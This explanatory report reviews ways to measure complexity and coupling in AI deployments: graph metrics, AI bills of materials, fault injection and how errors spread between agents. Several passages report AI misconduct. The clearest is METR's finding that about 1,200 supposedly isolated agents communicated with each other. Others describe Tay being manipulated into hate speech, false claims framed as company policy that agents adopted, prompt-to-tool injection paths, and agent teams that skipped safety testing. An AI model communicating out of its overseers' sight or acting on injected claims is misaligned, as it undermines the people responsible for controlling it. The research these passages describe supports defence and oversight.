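To find out which metrics went with the ratings, he used canonical correlation analysis. This technique looks for a weighted mixture of the metrics and a weighted mixture of the ratings that follow each other as closely as possible. A structure correlation then shows how closely a single metric follows the mixture. Five of the 15 metrics passed his threshold of 0.25:

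| Metric | Structure correlation | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity around the variables that the two versions define differently | 0.542 | 0.420 to 0.665 |
| Out-degree | 0.316 | 0.175 to 0.463 |
| Number of variables that change after one input | 0.315 | 0.174 to 0.461 |
| Cyclomatic complexity behind the outputs | 0.294 | 0.148 to 0.438 |
| In-degree | 0.272 | 0.127 to 0.421 |

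Only the first of these is convincing, because the other four intervals extend well below the threshold. Even the first shares only about 29 per cent of its variation with the mixture (0.542 squared).

The intervals also understate the uncertainty, because the study tested only six designs (three tasks in two versions each). Each metric could therefore take at most six different values, however many people gave ratings, which makes it almost impossible to tell the fifteen metrics apart. A different group of volunteers might well produce similar results, but the study provides little evidence about other systems. Sammarco acknowledged that he did not know whether the five metrics would be useful elsewhere, and that nobody could predict outcomes from their values alone.

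Four of the five measures also depend on comparing two versions of the same system. He calculated them only for the moments when the versions behaved differently or for the variables that they defined differently. This helps an engineer judge whether a redesign has made a system simpler, but it doesn't help someone compare an agent that pays invoices with one that books travel, since the two have no common design to start from. Only cyclomatic complexity behind the outputs avoids this problem.

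The outcome measured was people's ratings of the system, and no accidents occurred. The ratings are still relevant because interactive complexity depends partly on the observer. A link between a system's structure and people's confusion is therefore some evidence of construct validity. According to Sammarco, Vakil found a similar link in an aircraft autopilot, where the cyclomatic complexity of mode changes correlated with how complex they appeared to pilots.

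A problem found in pilot tests is at least as informative as the correlations. The screen showed the dimmer setting as a number and used a separate indicator to show whether the light had power. Some people looked only at the number, so they could see 100 while the light was off. The valve light at Three Mile Island gave the same kind of indirect information. Sammarco ended the confusion by adding two variables that showed the actual output of each light. Each new variable depends on at least two others, so it adds one point and at least two arrows to the graph, which raises the graph's cyclomatic complexity. But by Perrow's definition the system had become less complex, because people could now see what it was doing.

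He also found a hazard in the original specification. If the daylight sensor failed, the system kept using the last good reading, so a failure on a bright afternoon would leave the lights off that night even when someone came in. Keeping the last good reading is sensible for short faults, and so is saving electricity in daylight. Sammarco found the problem while working through the method and corrected it by making the system assume darkness whenever the sensor fails. Counting arrows can't distinguish the safe rule from the dangerous one, because both can connect the same variables.

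### Scoring AI systems by hand

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, applied Perrow's two properties directly to AI. Their method needs no graph. An analyst first chooses a target, meaning something that the AI system can affect, and then judges how tightly the system is coupled to its surroundings and how complex their interactions are. A three-by-three table turns the two judgments into a rating for the risk of a system accident:

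| Coupling | Linear interactions | Moderate interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium | High | Catastrophic |
| Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Low | Low | Low | Medium |

The table is equivalent to adding the scores for the two properties. If each property scores one, two or three points, a total of two or three is low, four is medium, five is high and six is catastrophic. Dams and universities, which Perrow put in opposite corners of his chart, therefore both rate as medium. But he expected system accidents from the combination of the two properties, so a high score on one should not make up for a low score on the other.

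What the ratings measure is also unclear. Williams and Yampolskiy call them the risk of a system accident in the text but the severity of one in the caption. They assess damage separately. For each target, the analyst estimates the most harm a malicious person could do by taking control of it, and a second table combines the energy in the system with the gap between how widely people use a technology and how well they understand it. This partly answers the objection that Perrow's chart mixes different hazards.

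Four indicators show whether people are likely to step in before an accident:

- time delay, or how long the system's output takes to have a significant effect, to the nearest order of magnitude (seconds, minutes, hours)
- observability, from 0 for a black box to 5 for a system whose workings anyone can follow
- human attention, or how often someone checks the system when nothing seems wrong
- correctability, from 0 for a failure that nobody can correct to 5 for one that is trivial to correct.

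They illustrate the method with the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. Its decisions take effect within seconds, and its owner may not check it for weeks. It scores 3 for observability and 5 for correctability, because the owner can reset the robot or sweep the floor by hand. The first target is the robot's movement around the home. They judge its coupling to be medium, because small changes in a room can alter the robot's path drastically, and its interactions to be moderate, so its risk is medium. The second target, the cleanliness of the floor, has loose coupling and linear interactions, so its risk is low. They estimate that the robot's movements could do at most about $200 of damage.

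A footnote reports that a similar robot had become tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, who needed paramedics to get free. That was more harm than the researchers had thought possible. The robot was apparently working normally, and the sleeper had made no obvious mistake. Even for a household appliance, their scheme missed the kind of unplanned interaction it was meant to detect.

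Williams and Yampolskiy used only three grades of coupling because finer distinctions were "likely to become arbitrary". Yet elsewhere they propose scales from 1 to 5 for both coupling and complexity, without a rule for converting these into the three grades. Even the three grades leave room for disagreement. Another rater might call the robot's coupling high, because it moves within seconds and nobody is watching, and that change alone would raise the risk from medium to high. They also describe the Roomba as only poorly observable but give it 3 out of 5.

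Their recommendations depend on these judgments. If the time delay is very small and observability or attention is poor, the owner should add some form of monitoring. If correctability is low and nobody can take the system offline, it needs a backup that does not use AI. If the risk of a system accident is medium or higher, the owner should reduce the complexity around the AI component and add centralised control. The rules are sensible, but they set no thresholds for "very small", "poor" or "low", and the third is broad enough to cover a vacuum cleaner.

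The researchers also scored Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew after users manipulated it into producing hate speech. They gave it the top rating, catastrophic, although the loss was reputational. They already knew the outcome when they scored it.

The effect of hindsight is easiest to see in their fictional case, HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Alongside coupling and complexity, they grade AI systems from 0 to 3 on properties such as the ability to escape control. Knowing the plot, they gave HAL a 2 for escape. They considered this unfair, so they rated HAL again as its engineers would have seen it before the disaster, and gave it a 0. Perrow admits to a similar problem in a footnote about his chart.

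Williams and Yampolskiy called for others to apply the framework to real systems. Some later work on AI risk has used Perrow's theory even more coarsely. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites it in sorting routes to catastrophe into linear and non-linear. The paper recommends traditional risk management for linear routes and methods such as Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis for non-linear ones. That method looks for hazards in how a whole system is controlled. Two categories are enough for choosing a method of analysis, and raters are more likely to agree on them, but they cannot be used to rank two non-linear deployments.

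### How the attempts compare

| Attempt | What was scored | Who or what produced the score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf's index, 36 refineries | Possible states of the plant; type of process | A formula and the researcher's knowledge of refineries | Releases, fires and explosions |
| Wolf, 70 refineries | Resources available to the refinery | The researcher | Accidental releases |
| Marley and colleagues, a steel plant and its customers | Interactive complexity; inventory | The researchers, using information on actual disruptions | Disruptions at customers' sites |
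| Sammarco, six designs of a lighting system | Three features of complexity, through 15 graph metrics | Calculation from a formal specification | Ratings by 28 people |
| Williams and Yampolskiy, a Roomba, Tay and HAL 9000 | Coupling, complexity and the chance of timely intervention | The two researchers' judgment | None |

The studies that used data on real accidents or disruptions are the hardest to transfer to AI, because each study's scores depend on the details of one industry. Sammarco's metrics transfer more easily, and two people with the same specification should calculate the same numbers, but he checked them only against people's impressions. The one method designed for AI has not been checked against any outcome.

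All the studies gave less attention to coupling than to complexity. Sammarco omitted coupling, and the others represented it by a type of process, a budget, a stock level or a three-point judgment. Only Williams and Yampolskiy asked how much time people have before an effect occurs, and an order-of-magnitude estimate was enough for them.

Repeating Wolf's design with AI would require a common record of failures across several dozen deployments that do the same job and share a hazard, such as payments departments that might pay a fraudster. Wolf could count accidental releases partly because US law requires companies to report those above a set quantity.

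## Can a dependency graph show how complex an AI deployment is?

Sammarco's graph metrics need only a map of which parts use each other's output, but the scores depend on how complete the map is and on the choices of the person who draws it.

### Drawing the graph

In a dependency graph, each component is a point, and an arrow runs from it to each component that uses its output, the direction a mistake would travel. In an AI deployment, the points are the models or agents, the prompts that instruct them, the documents they look up, shared memory, tools, and the people who approve or correct their work. If an agent reads and writes shared memory, an arrow runs in each direction between them.

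Permissions are harder to draw, because a rule such as "a manager must approve this email" has no output of its own. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) places the rule on the arrow from the agent to the tool. The paper's program, also called AgentFlow, draws the graph from the source code of agent software. In one example, a research agent can search the web and hand work to a second agent, which can send email if someone approves. The two agents also share a memory. Ordinary code-analysis software can miss the hand-off, because the code lists it as one of the research agent's settings and neither agent calls the other directly.

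The model decides during each run whether to search the web or hand over the work, so AgentFlow's graph includes every route the code allows. That may be far more routes than the model usually takes.

### How complete the data are

Most companies would start from a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable inventory of the parts in a program, rather than from source code. The latest official list of what an SBOM should contain is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, wrote with partner agencies in other countries. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, reports in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) that a G7 working group has adopted a similar list for AI, which ANSSI expects to change as AI develops. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), the G7 list covers dependency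 relationships, the lineage of models and the origin of datasets.

In practice, the inventories known as AI bills of materials have large gaps. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated bills for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Every bill gave basic facts such as the model's name and version, but the average completeness score was only 54 out of 100. About 39 per cent listed any datasets, and the field for the type of autonomy was blank in all of them. Each bill also describes a single model, so even a complete one would supply only one point in the graph of a company's refund system, and none of the arrows to the company's own tools.

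Inventories of whole agent programs often lack connections between items too. Wang and colleagues ran existing tools on 100 agent projects. One listed 3,615 items and no connections, and another listed 141 items and 22 connections. AgentFlow found 2,295 items and 1,008 connections.

Ordinary inventories also leave out most permissions. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, propose a format that records what an agent may access, remember, change and delegate, and who must approve its actions. They checked whether different kinds of inventory contain the information a reviewer would need to notice 14 categories of risk. Across 13 open-source agents, a software bill of materials covered 10.5 per cent of the applicable categories, an AI bill of materials 20.9 per cent, and their own format 100 per cent. They chose the categories themselves, which helps to explain the perfect score and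 probably lowered the other two. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes another format, the "Agent Bill of Materials", which covers prompts, memory and tool servers, and notes that it is not yet a ratified standard.

Without a standard, different tools draw different graphs of the same software. Wang and colleagues ran three tools on 60 projects. The last column below applies the formula for cyclomatic complexity, arrows minus points plus two, to the medians:

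| Tool | Median points | Median connections | Cyclomatic complexity from the medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFlow | 17 | 28 | 13 |
| Agentic Radar | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Agent-Wiz | 4 | 0 | −2 |

The last column is only a rough illustration, because the median number of points and the median number of connections may come from different projects. One value is negative because the formula assumes a connected graph. Still, a buyer who compared one supplier's AgentFlow score with another's Agent-Wiz score would mostly be comparing the tools. AgentFlow's own median was 208 points across all 5,399 projects that Wang and colleagues collected. This differs from the median in the table, probably because they merged detailed categories to compare the three tools.

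Agent traces, the logs of what agents did during a run, can show which routes the agents used, but Zhao (2026), in *GRADE*, points out that they do not show what each step relied on. Suppose a booking agent reads a price, holds a reservation and then confirms it. If the price changes before the confirmation, the confirmation relies on an outdated price, even though the trace shows every step in the right order. Zhao therefore labels each dependency by the evidence for it. It is "observed" if the trace shows a step using a particular file or database row, "declared" if extra logging records it, and "inferred" if the analyst has to assume it. Even an observed dependency shows only that two steps used the same resource, not that the later step relied on the earlier one.

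### Two refund systems

Two imaginary systems refund customers and share a hazard, which is paying someone who is not entitled to a refund. In system A, one model reads the customer's message and the company's refund policy and recommends a decision. A person approves it, and the payment system issues the refund. In system B, an intake agent summarises the request, a checking agent compares it with the policy, and a payment agent issues the refund. The three agents communicate through a shared memory.

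| Arrows in system A | Arrows in system B |
|---|---|
| Customer message → model | Customer message → intake agent |
| Policy store → model | Policy store → intake agent |
| Model → person | Policy store → checking agent |
| Person → payment system | Intake agent → shared memory |
| | Shared memory → intake agent |
| | Checking agent → shared memory |
| | Shared memory → checking agent |
| | Shared memory → payment agent |
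| | Payment agent → payment system |

System A has five points and four arrows, so its cyclomatic complexity is 4 − 5 + 2 = 1. System B has seven points and nine arrows, which gives 9 − 7 + 2 = 4.

Two other measures are closer to what people worry about. The reach of a component is the share of the other components that a fault in it could affect. To calculate it, count the points that someone can get to from the component by following the arrows, and divide by the number of other points:

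$$R(v) = \frac{\text{other points reachable from } v}{n - 1},$$

where *n* is the number of points in the graph. An outdated policy in system A could affect the model, the person and the payment system, so the policy store's reach is three out of four, or 75 per cent. In system B it is five out of six, or 83 per cent. In both systems, no component has a higher reach. Reach is an upper limit, since the person in system A may notice the mistake and stop it.

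However, high reach does not imply interactive complexity. The first station on an assembly line has a reach of 100 per cent because every other station comes after it, yet the line is linear.

In a graph, a feedback loop is a path of arrows that returns to its starting point. System A has none. System B has two, because the intake agent and the checking agent each write to the shared memory and read from it. If the intake agent wrongly notes that a customer has sent a receipt, it may later read its own note and treat it as confirmation. Cyclomatic complexity does not measure feedback loops. If we replaced the two arrows from the memory to these agents with one from the customer's message to the checking agent and one from the policy store to the payment agent, the graph would still have nine arrows and a score of four, but no loops.

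The paths in the graph are the most useful information about the hazard. In A, every path to the payment system passes through the person. In B, one path runs from the customer's message through the intake agent, the memory and the payment agent, bypassing the checking agent. Unless the payment agent's instructions make it wait for the check, it could pay based only on the intake agent's summary. An engineer can find this gap in the graph and close it, but none of the three scores would reveal it.

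Scores can also mislead about the person's role in system A. If the company removes the approval step, the graph has four points and three arrows, and its cyclomatic complexity is still one. The highest reach falls from 75 to 67 per cent, because the formula counts the person only as one more component that a mistake could affect. If the company instead keeps approval for large refunds and lets the model issue small ones directly, complexity rises to two, which is higher than when the person approves every refund or none.

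A record of permissions would handle this better. Dutta and Moharir made 33 changes to their descriptions of agents, such as adding tools or removing approval steps, and their software identified the type of every change.

### How the boundary changes the score

System B's score also depends on how much detail the analyst draws. If all three agents run on the same model, one analyst might add the model as an eighth point, with an arrow to each agent. Another might treat the agents and their memory as one product and draw them as a single point.

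| Drawing | Points | Arrows | Cyclomatic complexity | Feedback loops | Highest reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| System B | 7 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 83% |
| System B with the shared model | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 71% |
| System B with the agents and memory as one box | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 67% |

The three drawings of system B describe the same software on the same day, but its complexity ranges from one to six depending on the drawing. Drawn as a single box, B has the same complexity as system A and a lower reach. A supplier who sells B as a single product might draw it that way in good faith, and a buyer who can't see inside would have little choice but to do the same.

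The measures can also change in opposite directions. Adding the shared model to the graph reveals a common-mode connection and raises the complexity from four to six, but it lowers the highest reach from 83 to 71 per cent. The reach falls because a wrong policy still affects the same five components, but out of seven others instead of six.

Setting a rule for the level of detail in advance would remove some of this freedom. For example, raters could draw a separate point for anything that can fail or change on its own, so an agent and the model it runs on would always be two points. System A would gain one point and one arrow, leaving its complexity at one, while system B would score six. B would then clearly be the more complex of the two, and two raters with the same documents should agree on that.

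Even with this rule, it is unclear where the map should end. The shared model runs on hardware that needs electricity, and several companies may use the same data centre. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025) describes an AI system in eleven layers, from hardware and power up to the agents, and lists mapping the dependencies between layers as an open research problem.

### Does the shape of the graph predict failure?

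Zhao tested whether dependencies help predict which agent runs fail. The data came from six collections of runs in which agents used databases, fixed software or navigated websites. A failure meant that the agent did not complete its task, so the failures were not accidents in Perrow's sense.

Zhao summarised each run's dependencies in four numbers: the number of dependencies per step, the length of the longest chain, the largest share of the run that relied directly on one step, and the largest share of the run that one step relied on. The third is similar to reach but leaves out indirect effects. Zhao then asked whether these numbers improved on a prediction from the run's size alone, meaning its counts of steps, tool calls, decisions and agents.

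They did so in three of the six collections. In the largest improvement, the probability that the prediction would rank a failed run as riskier than a successful one rose from 66 to 80 per cent, where guessing would give 50. But the gains depended on the statistical model and on which tasks were in the sample.

Zhao tested whether the pattern of dependencies mattered by comparing the real graphs with fake ones. In the most important comparison, each step kept its number of dependencies, but they pointed to different earlier steps. The fake graphs predicted failure about as well as the real ones in all six collections. In the collection with the largest improvement, a graph that linked every step to the one before it did slightly better than the real one. The test had limited power to detect a difference, because two of the four numbers depend only on how many dependencies each step has and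 so could not change in the rewired graphs. Still, the results don't support the idea that knowing exactly which step relied on which helps forecast failure.

The result also shows how easily a graph measure can turn into a measure of size. When a trace contains no evidence of what a step relied on, an analyst might assume that it used every earlier step. A run of *n* steps then has

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

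dependencies, which is 45 for a run of ten steps and 190 for a run of twenty, whatever the agent was doing. Wolf's refinery index had the same weakness. Anyone who wants to show that a graph score measures complexity should therefore check that it improves on a simple count of components.

### The arrows that nobody drew

The interactions that worried Perrow are also the least likely to appear on the graph. System B has seven points, so its graph could have 42 arrows (7 × 6). The analyst drew nine, and leaving out each of the other 33 amounts to claiming that one component does not directly use another's output. Some of those claims may be wrong. For example, the intake agent might save its summaries in the company's help-desk records, and the payment agent might search those records for a customer's bank details. An analyst who assumes the agents communicate through the shared memory would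 see no reason to draw either connection.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with each other. A dependency graph drawn from the design would have shown no arrows between them, so a score based on it would have treated them as separate systems. A graph of 1,200 agents could have more than 1.4 million arrows, too many to rule out one at a time.

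Automated tools also miss connections. Wang and colleagues used AgentFlow to look for paths by which text in a prompt could influence a sensitive tool, such as one that sends messages or runs commands, and found them in 238 of the 5,399 projects. They then examined 100 agents that had powerful tools but no such path reported by AgentFlow, and found that nine did have one. Most of the misses involved custom code or tools that the program attaches while running. AgentFlow also works only on Python programs that use one of five common frameworks, so it can't map finished products such as coding assistants.

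One remedy is to measure how often the map turns out to be wrong. An organisation would save a dated copy of its graph and trace the path of every incident and near miss that followed. It would then calculate

$$U = \frac{\text{incidents whose path includes a point or arrow missing from the earlier graph}}{\text{all incidents with a known path}}.$$

If investigators traced 20 incidents in system B and six of them involved a connection missing from the graph, the unmapped share would be 30 per cent. With so few incidents, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be wide, from about 15 to 52 per cent.

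This measure is closer to Perrow's idea than cyclomatic complexity is, since it counts interactions that people had not foreseen. But an analyst could reduce it to zero by drawing all 42 possible arrows, so the organisation should also report how many arrows its graph contains. The measured share would also be too low if incidents go unnoticed or can't be traced, because those are more likely to involve unknown connections. A new deployment has no score, because the measure depends on past incidents.

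An incident can also arise through dependencies that everyone knew about, as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander did. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, propose a graphical notation, "Agentology", for drawing interacting AI systems. They are interested in emergent behaviour, which they define as behaviour of the whole system that nobody can deduce from its individual components. A correct diagram shows where such behaviour could arise, but someone still has to run the system to see whether it does.

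### Naming a safety lead

A change can make a deployment safer without altering its graph. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to do both, so the task showed how the agents traded safety against cost. The researchers measured safety as the share of sepsis patients that the finished program chose to treat.

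In each team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers, who shared a workspace but had no direct links to each other. Teams usually wrote less safe programs than single agents, but the gap varied greatly. The team using Mythos Preview, the most capable model, scored about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent, while the team using Sonnet 4.6 scored only about one point lower. Both teams had the same graph apart from the name of the model.

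The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix it when they saw that it was missing patients. In another version, the manager made one of the eight programmers responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change anyone's code. This raised the safety score by an average of 26 points across the five models, to about the same level as a single agent's. When the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, about three-quarters of the gain disappeared. That fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because they did not assign these behaviours at random.

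The gain did not fully carry over to another task, in which the agents built a news recommender that scored lower on safety the more misinformation it showed. Naming a safety lead added only 1.5 points on that task, which could easily have been chance. The most reliable combination was naming a lead and having the manager write a safety specification, which added 32 points on the sepsis task and 8.5 on the recommender.

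A dependency graph would not show the safety lead. Only the instructions changed. The team had the same nine agents and the same links, and the programmers could already edit files in the shared workspace. Dutta and Moharir's format includes a fingerprint of each prompt, which would show that the wording had changed but not that someone was now responsible for the whole program. An analyst could draw the lead's authority as an arrow to each of the other seven programmers, but that would raise the cyclomatic complexity by seven, as though the team had become harder to control.

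However, a group chat, which Srinivasan and colleagues also tried, would change the graph. If the chat is drawn as a shared memory that all nine agents read and write, it adds one point and 18 arrows, which raises the complexity by 17. Its average gain on the sepsis task was 12.5 points, but this was not statistically significant, and the chat did not reliably help across models. Having the agents review each other's work also adds arrows and did not reliably help either.

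By Perrow's definition, the safety lead may well have made the team less complex, because a lead who runs the whole program can see failures that eight programmers working on separate parts would miss. Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data. An organisation could do the same with its own traces and report the result next to the dependency graph.

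## Can the spread of errors between agents be measured?

Researchers measure how often errors spread between agents through fault injection, in which they put an error into a system on purpose and track where it goes. A dependency graph shows only where an error could spread. In the refund system with three agents, a tester might add a false statement to the intake agent's summary, such as a claim that the customer has already returned the goods. The tester then records whether the checking and payment agents repeat it, act on it or reject it. Language models' outputs vary from run to run, so the experiment needs many repeats. It also needs runs of the same cases without the false statement, because the agents might make the same mistake anyway.

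### Treating an error like an infection

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model a false claim as a disease that spreads among agents working in rounds. An agent counts as having adopted the claim if its output states or depends on it, but not if it mentions the claim only to reject it. The transmission rate, β, is the probability per round that an agent holding the claim passes it to an agent that reads its output. The recovery rate, δ, is the probability per round that an agent holding the claim drops it, for instance after checking a source.

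Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent *i* holds the claim in round *t*. For agent *j* to pass it to agent *i*, agent *j* must hold the claim and the transmission must succeed, which has probability $\beta s_j(t)$. The probability that this does not happen is $1 - \beta s_j(t)$. If agent *i* reads several agents and each influences it independently, the probability that at least one of them passes on the claim is

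$$f_i(t) = 1 - \prod_{j}\bigl(1 - \beta s_j(t)\bigr).$$

For example, if β is 0.5 and agent *i* reads two agents that both certainly hold the claim, the result is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

An agent holds the claim in the next round either because it already did and has not dropped it, or because it did not and has now picked it up:

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1 - s_i(t)\bigr) f_i(t).$$

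Early in an outbreak all these probabilities are small, and the product of two small probabilities is small enough to ignore. The equation then simplifies to

$$s_i(t+1) \approx (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \beta \sum_{j} s_j(t).$$

Each round, the error loses a share δ and gains β times whatever arrives over the connections. How much arrives across the whole network depends on its spectral radius, ρ. To picture this, suppose every agent starts with one copy of a message, and in each round forwards whatever it has just received to everyone who reads it. The spectral radius is the factor by which the number of copies grows per round in the long run. (Formally, it is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue of the connection matrix, a table with a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 elsewhere.)

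| Layout of five agents | Copies after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 rounds | Spectral radius |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads everyone else | 5, 20, 80, 320, 1,280 | 4 |
| A hub exchanges messages with the other four | 5, 8, 20, 32, 80 | 2 |
| A one-way chain | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0 |

With the hub, the number of copies quadruples every two rounds, which is the same as doubling every round. In the chain the copies run out, because nothing ever comes back. Putting this into the simplified equation, the error grows by a factor of about $1 - \delta + \beta\rho$ per round, which is greater than one when

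$$\beta\rho > \delta.$$

### The chain that should have been safe

To test the model, Xie and colleagues gave a random codeword to one of five agents, let the agents run for five rounds, and checked which outputs contained an exact copy. They did this 20 times for each layout and then searched for the values of β and δ that best fitted the results.

| Layout | Fitted β | Fitted δ | β × spectral radius | Expected from the threshold | Agents with the codeword at the end |
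|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone connected | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | Grows | 98% |
| Two-way hub | 0.67 | 0 | 1.34 | Grows | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | Dies out | 92% |

The chain contradicts the threshold, and the way Xie and colleagues built its matrix does not explain why. Each agent links only to the next, so the matrix's spectral radius is exactly zero and its product with β cannot exceed δ for any value of β.

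The threshold fails because it concerns whether an error keeps multiplying over many rounds. In a chain it can't, since no agent hears its own mistake again. But an error can reach all five agents without multiplying, as long as it survives four hand-offs. If each hand-off succeeds 92 per cent of the time and agents get no second chance, the five agents hold the codeword with probabilities of 100, 92, 85, 78 and 72 per cent, an average of 85 per cent. Later rounds give an agent that missed it another chance. The long-run prediction may be right, but the experiment lasted only five rounds, and with a 0.5 per cent chance of dropping the codeword each round, the first agent would need about 140 rounds to have an even chance of losing it.

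In a one-way pipeline, then, the spread of errors depends on β but not on the spectral radius. Reach on the dependency graph is a better warning sign than the spectral radius, because the first agent in a chain can affect all the others.

The other results also limit the threshold's use. Xie and colleagues added randomly chosen backward arrows to a chain. Adding arrows can never lower the spectral radius, yet final adoption fell to 82 per cent. The fitted β also ranges from 0.37 to 0.92. If β described only how readily an agent repeats what it reads, it should be about the same in every layout. Perhaps an agent that reads four messages gives less attention to each. Whatever the reason, a tester can't measure β in one layout and use it to predict the spread in another.

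The fit is also less direct than it looks. In the experiment, one agent received the codeword, but the fitted model gives all five agents the same starting probability of holding it, equal to the average rate observed after the first round. In the chain, the model's first agent never becomes more likely to hold the codeword, because no other agent sends it messages. Xie and colleagues call the threshold a heuristic, not a "calibrated risk predictor".

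Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, found a different problem with chains. Their agents updated a small record over 12 steps, and the researchers totalled its deviations from the correct values. The chain should have been the most stable layout according to the spectral radius of a related matrix, which sums direct and indirect influence. Instead it had the largest total error, 2,094, compared with 1,241 for agents that criticised each other's work and then voted, and 1,184 for agents whose proposals a judge combined.

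Nobody planted errors in these runs. Parks and Alharthi propose that every agent adds a small error of its own. Combining four attempts at each step should halve the random part, since averaging *k* independent errors divides their typical size by the square root of *k*. A chain does no averaging, so it passes each error on in full. The chain's total error was 1.7 to 1.8 times that of the other layouts, close to the predicted factor of two. The evidence comes from one small model and only three layouts, so any measure has a one-in-six chance of ranking the layouts perfectly by luck.

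### The same network can stop one error and spread another

Xie and colleagues also planted a false claim in systems built with six common frameworks for multi-agent software. They put the claim, an outdated notice about a change of data source, in the first agent's instructions. By the end, every agent in five of the systems had adopted it, even where one agent reviewed the others, and 89 per cent of agents had adopted it in the sixth.

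How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In two systems with a hub, which is a common-mode connection, an error planted in the hub reached every agent. An error planted in one of the other agents reached only 16 per cent of agents in one system and 10 per cent in the other.

The wording of the claim mattered just as much. In a separate test, the researchers inserted a false claim as an ordinary message, as an outsider might. When they stated the claim plainly, it rarely corrupted the final result, although it did so in 47 per cent of runs for one combination of framework and task. When they presented it as company policy, it corrupted the final result in 85 to 100 per cent of runs in five of the six frameworks. In the sixth, CrewAI, the figure was 32 to 52 per cent, depending on the task. CrewAI has the same hub layout as LangGraph, where the figure was 100 per cent.

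A transmission rate applies only to the claim and system tested. A tester who plants only clumsy errors will find a low rate, even though the same system may pass on a plausible error almost every time.

Xie and colleagues also built a filter that splits each message into separate claims and blocks those that contradict what it has already confirmed. In LangGraph, with the graph unchanged, the filter's lightest setting reduced β from 0.42 to 0.07 and final adoption from 80 to 18 per cent. βρ remained above δ, so by the threshold the error should still have grown, but growth of about 12 per cent a round has little effect in a short run.

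### Predicting the whole from its parts

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measure each agent separately and then calculate how the whole system should respond. Their method, REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), runs the system twice for each question, once normally and once with an error inserted. Another language model compares the runs and scores, from 0 to 1, how much each agent's input and output changed, with separate scores for factual errors, hallucinations, unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance.

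From many such pairs, Yu and colleagues estimate how much changes in other agents' outputs alter an agent's input, and how much a change in its input alters its output. They then multiply these effects along each path through the system and add up the paths. Suppose an inserted error changes the intake agent's input by 0.5 and the agent passes on 80 per cent of the change, so its output changes by 0.4. This output is part of the payment agent's input, which changes by half as much, 0.2. If the payment agent passes on 90 per cent, this path contributes 0.18. A second path, through the checking agent, might contribute another 0.06, for a total of 0.24.

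The method treats each round of a loop as a separate step, so the number of paths is always finite. A one-way chain therefore gets a finite, positive score, whereas its spectral radius is zero.

The researchers tested REPA on questions whose answers require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They used three of Alibaba's Qwen models in six workflows: a sequence, parallel voting, a debate, a hierarchy, a feedback loop and a fully connected team. For each model, they compared REPA's ranking of the test conditions with the ranking by measured response, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. REPA's correlations were 0.84, 0.85 and 0.83. Those for direct regression, which predicts the final change from the inserted one and ignores the agents in between, were 0.58, 0.46 and 0.36.

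REPA was only slightly better than direct regression at predicting the size of the response, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 compared with 0.25 to 0.26. Part of its advantage in ranking may come from using information about where the error was introduced, which the regression lacked. The regression pooled cases in which the error was in the shared input, and so reached every agent that read it, with cases in which it reached only one agent. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points in the first kind of case and by about 2 to 4 points in the second.

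Yu and colleagues disclose a weakness in the scoring. The model that scored the changes in this experiment also received a description of the error they had meant to insert and an instruction not to treat it as evidence. A later check compared the scoring model with two stronger ones but used a different procedure, so it does not validate these scores.

REPA measures how strongly a system responds to inserted errors, not how likely it is to fail. The fully connected team using the 14-billion-parameter model answered only 38 per cent of questions correctly before anyone inserted an error. A system that is usually wrong and ignores new information would get a low REPA score.

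The method may be more useful for finding faults. When the researchers disabled one agent, a version of REPA that works backwards from the changes identified the disabled agent in 77 per cent of cases. Using the changes alone, without allowing for what each agent had inherited from others, identified it in 43 per cent.

### Two meanings of "error amplification"

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and architecture. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work alone and the system joins their answers without checking them. In a centralised team, the agents report to an orchestrator. In a decentralised team, they debate each other, and in a hybrid team they do both.

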